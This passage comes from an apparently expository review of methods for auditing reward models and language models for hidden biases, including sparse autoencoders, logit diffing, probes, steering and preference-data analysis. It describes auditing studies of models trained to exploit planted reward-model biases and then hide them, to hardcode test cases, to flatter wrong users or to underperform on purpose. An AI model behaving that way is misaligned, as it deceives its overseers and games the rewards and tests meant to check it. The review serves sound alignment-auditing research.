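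Riggs thought features from his own implementation, which hadn't found all the ones that mattered, were unlikely to reveal biases across a large dataset to an auditor with no hypothesis. He expected more compute, SAEs at more layers and better filtering to help. He was more hopeful about using features to explain a particular answer that seems to score too high. The auditor can compare it with an ordinary answer and look up which features differ and how much each affects the score. This helps the auditor form a hypothesis. Features also isolate the effect of the suspected cause, because they show when an edit has changed something else that the model rewards.

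Like the baseline, this second use starts from an answer that somebody has already found suspicious. The remaining claim is that features make the next steps faster or more precise. The precision is only partial, since ablating the features in that study seldom closed the whole gap in score.

The reader who counted phrases in the training dialogues confirmed the penalty for URLs without running the reward model. But he counted URLs after Riggs had named them, so the counts show that the bias was easy to confirm but are little evidence of how easy it was to find. Riggs also suggested training linear probes directly on high and low reward, with a penalty that keeps the probes different from each other, to see whether they explain more of the reward difference than the features do or suggest as many ways to fool the model. He hadn't run this comparison.

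### An auditing game with 52 planted biases

A fair comparison of audit methods needs a model whose hidden biases are already known. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one in 2025 (not the Marks of the 2023 sentiment experiments). They invented 52 reward model preferences, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, even where it makes no sense. They trained a language model to believe that reward models have these preferences and to exploit them, then trained it to hide that it did. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model detected its hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the remaining team failed even after tens of researcher-hours.

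The audited model was a chatbot, which corresponds to the policy in RLHF. The game did not require a reward model that gave higher scores for chocolate, so the auditors had no score to split into features. The game is therefore closest to the training claim, because it tests whether auditors can work out what a policy has learned to do for reward.

It is also weak evidence about any single tool. The teams had different access to the model, and a team that used an SAE might have succeeded without it. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer, so the researchers couldn't repeat the audit without the SAE.

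Simple prompting can also fail. In another 2025 game, auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and they classified one of the five correctly. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that black-box access, which lets an auditor prompt a model but not examine its activations, wasn't enough.

### What an agent finds with and without an SAE

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues made the game repeatable by having AI agents instead of people audit the 52-bias model. Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or faking solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that show it or documents that describe it. They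 then trained the models not to confess, using two methods.

In every condition, the agent can chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. There are 16 runs per model with each tool, or 896 runs per tool in total. The large total matters because with only 16 runs on one model, the measured success rate could easily be 23 points above or below a true rate of 35%.

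With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three black-box tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent reads all the responses. One tool has the audited model continue raw text, one has it write the user's next message, and one writes the beginning of the model's answer. When the agent had to write the inputs for the same techniques itself, success stayed at about 35%. Much of the gain therefore came from trying many different inputs.

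SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. The SAE tool listed the 50 most active features at each token of 50 general prompts, after a language model had removed tokens where the features had no common theme. The tool did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with chat and the SAE tool, where features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. But on the same model it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the black-box tools, and in 14 with activation oracles, which use a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

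Features can help an auditor form hypotheses, as Riggs hopes, only if the auditor recognises what they suggest, and in the failed audits the agent often didn't. For a model that hardcodes test cases, the SAE's list included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the right answer. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

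An SAE might do better on a reward model. The agent's tool ranked features by activation because a chatbot has no single output to attribute to them. An auditor of a reward model can instead rank features by their effect on the reward difference. The SAE was also a published one for Llama 3.3 70B, the model Sheshadri and colleagues started from, so it may lack features for the planted behaviours. But black-box search is also easier on a reward model, because the model returns a number for any text in one forward pass and refusals can't conceal its preferences.

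Planted behaviours may differ from natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures tools by the same kind of uplift, but says it is unclear whether the uplift carries over to natural behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant behaviours may leave a small, easily read trace in the activations. But such a trace should help tools that read activations, so it can't explain why the SAE did poorly.

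### Finding the planted biases from output probabilities

Kocher and colleagues' method doesn't use activations at all. It compares a model's logits before and after training. For each token v in the vocabulary and each position in some ordinary text,

Δ(v) = logit of v after training − logit of v before training

At every position, the method records the 100 tokens with the largest Δ, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The idea is that a model trained on documents about cakes will assign "cake" a slightly higher probability everywhere, even in a text about tax law. The recommended amount of text is small, consisting of the first 30 tokens from each of 1,000 passages.

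Kocher and colleagues applied the method to a public replication of the 52-bias model, made from Llama 3.3 70B. The top tokens related to at least a third of the biases. The first four were versions of "AI", followed by "Kotlin", a programming language in which reward models supposedly penalise one kind of code, and "chocolate" was eighth. The results also depended on the text used. Spanish and multilingual passages brought up colour words, matching an invented preference for colour words in Spanish answers, and mathematics problems revealed a preference for writing probabilities as odds.

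Finding a third of the biases is a good result for so little computation, but matching tokens to biases is much easier with the list of 52 at hand. "JavaScript" ranked 31st, and Kocher and colleagues match it to a supposed penalty for semicolons. An auditor without the list would learn only that training involved JavaScript in some way. A boosted token also doesn't show that the model acts on the bias, since text that merely discusses Kotlin could have the same effect. An auditor would still need to investigate each token, as with the entries in a feature shortlist.

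The experiment doesn't compare these leads with leads from an SAE, but Kocher and colleagues did compare their method with Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between the two models' activations and looks for related tokens. On models trained on a narrow subject, their method found more relevant tokens and helped an agent make better guesses about the training, even when up to two thirds of the training text was unrelated to that subject.

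Diff Mining needs next-token logits, so it can be applied to the policy but not directly to a scalar reward model. An auditor could compare the policy before and after RLHF on the same passages and look for tokens that training made more likely. If "##" and "**" ranked near the top, that would be some evidence that the policy had learned to write more Markdown. No test on the reward model alone can provide that evidence. Nobody has reported whether the signal is strong enough to detect after ordinary RLHF, where the changes are broader than in the planted model.

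### Auditing a reward model from its scores

For a trait that the auditor has already named, a matched-pair test needs two scores per pair and no access to the model's weights. Knowing which traits to test is harder. A study by He and colleagues gives some evidence on how well a ready-made list works. They used Contrastive Explanations, a 2024 method that varies answers along a fixed set of attributes, and had GPT-4o choose the three most relevant attributes for each pair. Only 19% to 23% of these explanations passed their two-way editing test, compared with 35% to 38% when GPT-4o wrote its own. The fixed attributes may still matter on average, since the test checks only whether they explain a particular pair.

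A language model can also run the whole search. According to He and colleagues, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), by Atticus Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, uses a language model to propose biases and validate them in repeated rounds. RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, found six candidate biases from 50 answer pairs scored by one reward model. These were padding, polished wording, repeating details from the user's question, adding neighbouring topics, assertive phrasing and precise statements of uncertainty.

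They then tried to train such biases out of three reward models. A language model rewrote rejected answers to include a candidate bias, and He and colleagues trained each reward model to keep preferring the chosen answer. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to such biases, and JudgeBench tests general ability to judge answers. The table gives scores in percent.

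| Reward model | Further training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama) | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork (Qwen) | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
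| | Ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

Ordinary data accounts for more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench in all three models. On JudgeBiasBench, most of the improvement in the first two models needed the targeted data. Skywork hardly changed in any condition.

So an auditor can find biases from scores alone and make some progress in removing them. But the control doesn't test whether discovering the biases mattered. To test that, He and colleagues would have to train a third version on biases from a standard list, such as length and flattery. They also included two collections of known reward-hacking patterns in the explainer's training data, so it may have learned to look for some of the biases it found.

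### Reading biases from the preference data

A reward model learns its preferences from data, so an auditor can start by examining the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose surface patterns, such as whether an answer has more than five list items, as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text. The language model doesn't see which answers people chose. Ravuru and Srivastava then use statistical tests, corrected for the number of patterns tested, to select the patterns that predict those choices in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

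They ran this search on each of the six parts of RewardBench 2. In Focus, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer. In Safety, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, and the odds of the associated label were 161 times as high when it was present. Markdown headers were informative in Factuality. In the instruction-following part, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

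Ravuru and Srivastava say that this recovers known reward-model biases, but they tested no reward model on these patterns. The results describe the benchmark's answers and labels, and a reward model may or may not rely on the same patterns. In their own experiments, text classifiers did not always rely on the patterns found in a dataset. They found ten patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, then removed each pattern from test sentences and checked whether the prediction changed. They did this with two related language models trained on the data, and the older one, BERT, relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no confirmed effect on either model. On two sets of film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns they could test.

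An SAE can search preference data too, without ever touching a reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, turn each answer into a text embedding, a vector that represents its content, and subtract the embedding of answer B from that of answer A. They train a small SAE on these differences, with 32 features and about four active per pair. A language model names each feature, and they discard names that fail to predict the feature's activity on new pairs. For each feature j they then fit

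P(people prefer A) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γ ℓ)

where z_j is the feature's activation, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, β_j and γ are fitted constants. A positive β_j means that people tend to prefer answers with the feature, for a given length.

A dictionary of 32 features is short enough to read in full, so this audit needs no shortlist. It still captures much of what a reward model learns. On average across seven datasets, predictions from the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as those of a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. When annotators had explained their choice between a pair, the explanation matched at least one active feature 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random inactive features.

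The most useful finding was that refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. This was often because users preferred an unsafe answer. Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on safety rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, with no clear loss elsewhere. The experiment would be worth repeating with pairs chosen by searching for refusal phrases, since refusals are easy to recognise from their wording.

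Movva and colleagues report that the SAE found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that prompts a language model to describe the data. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the unsafe preferences on LMArena. This is the clearest case among the studies here of an SAE finding something that a simpler method missed, although the researchers who made the comparison also developed the SAE method.

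Movva and colleagues did not apply the method to questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because text embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. They also point out that the features may not cause people's preferences. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, but the examples suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions and that annotators did not object to the subject itself.

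The 2024 study's preference model was trained on one of the seven datasets, a set of dialogues. In that dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. An auditor who saw this would probably have tested "I don't know" next, so the data alone could have led to the study's finding about that phrase. Phrase counts could confirm its finding about URLs.

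Padding an answer with "Thank you. No problem!" is different, because the training dialogues probably contain no answer like it, so analysing them would not have revealed the pattern. Finding it requires running the reward model on text unlike its training data. Biases of this kind matter because a policy in training can produce such text too. But an auditor needs only the reward model's scores to test for them, and a language model that writes thousands of odd variations of an answer might find them sooner than an SAE.

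### Comparisons with probes and simple steering

For detecting a trait that the auditor can name, the evidence gives little reason to prefer SAE features to a linear probe, which uses the whole activation and is easier to train than an SAE. In Movva and colleagues' study, the sparse features improved on guessing by 84% as much as the original embeddings did, so the SAE lost some of the information about people's preferences. Liu, Li and colleagues' reward model did at least as well with the whole activation as with any set of SAE directions.

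Simple steering methods vary a lot in how well they work. Sheshadri and colleagues tested two fixed vectors, each added to the activations of their 56 models. The first, taken from the contrast between honest and dishonest answers, lowered the agent's success to 22.3% because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The second, taken from openings that tend to draw out a confession, beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. It was one of the two best tools that use a model's internals, ahead of the SAE. Neither test involved removing a bias from a reward model, which is the more relevant use. SteerRM's comparison with a mean difference vector tested that use, but the vector was too strong for the comparison to be fair.

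The best argument for SAEs is that they list concepts nobody thought to test. Probes and steering vectors need examples of a concept, so someone has to think of it first. An auditor with probes for headings and flattery would not have found the low win rate for sustainability. After an SAE lists the concepts, the auditor can build matched pairs for the surprising ones and measure their effect without the SAE. However, prompting a language model and mining logits also produce candidates without a prior hypothesis. How useful an SAE of the reward model is to an audit depends on whether it adds candidates that these methods miss, and on how long the false ones take to check.

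None of these studies shows whether auditors find more with SAE features than with simpler methods, because none gives auditors the same reward model with and without an SAE. Such an experiment would be feasible. Researchers could plant known biases in a few dozen reward models by altering preference labels, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues did when they changed the reward for headings. Agents with equal budgets would then audit each model, half of them using an SAE and half using only scores and preference data. A finding would count if a matched-pair test on new prompts confirmed it. Detecting an increase in the success rate from 35% to 45% with 80% power would take about 370 independent runs per group. Runs on the same model are not independent, so the researchers would need many models as well as many runs.

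### What each method needs

The table compares the methods by what an auditor must have before starting. "Hypothesis" means the auditor must name the trait in advance.

| Method | Access | Hypothesis | Main cost | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and editing scored answers | Scores | No | Reading time | Biases that a person notices in the text |
| Matched-pair test | Scores | Yes | Writing clean edits | The size of a named trait's effect on the score |
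| Language-model search, such as RewardExplainer | Scores | No | Many rewrites, and training if the explainer is reusable | Biases that a language model can describe and edit |
| UNMASK's pattern search | Preference data | No | Language-model calls and statistical tests | Surface patterns in the data that code can express |
| SAE on preference data | Preference data and text embeddings | No | A small SAE and automatic labels | Broad traits that predict people's choices |
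| Diff Mining | Logits of the policy before and after training | No | Both models run on about 1,000 short passages | Words that training made more likely |
| Linear probe | Reward model's activations and labelled examples | Yes | Labelling | Whether the activations represent a named trait |
| SAE on the reward model | Weights and a large body of text | No | Training or checking the SAE, then gradients and ablations | Features on which the score depends, including some the auditor didn't expect |
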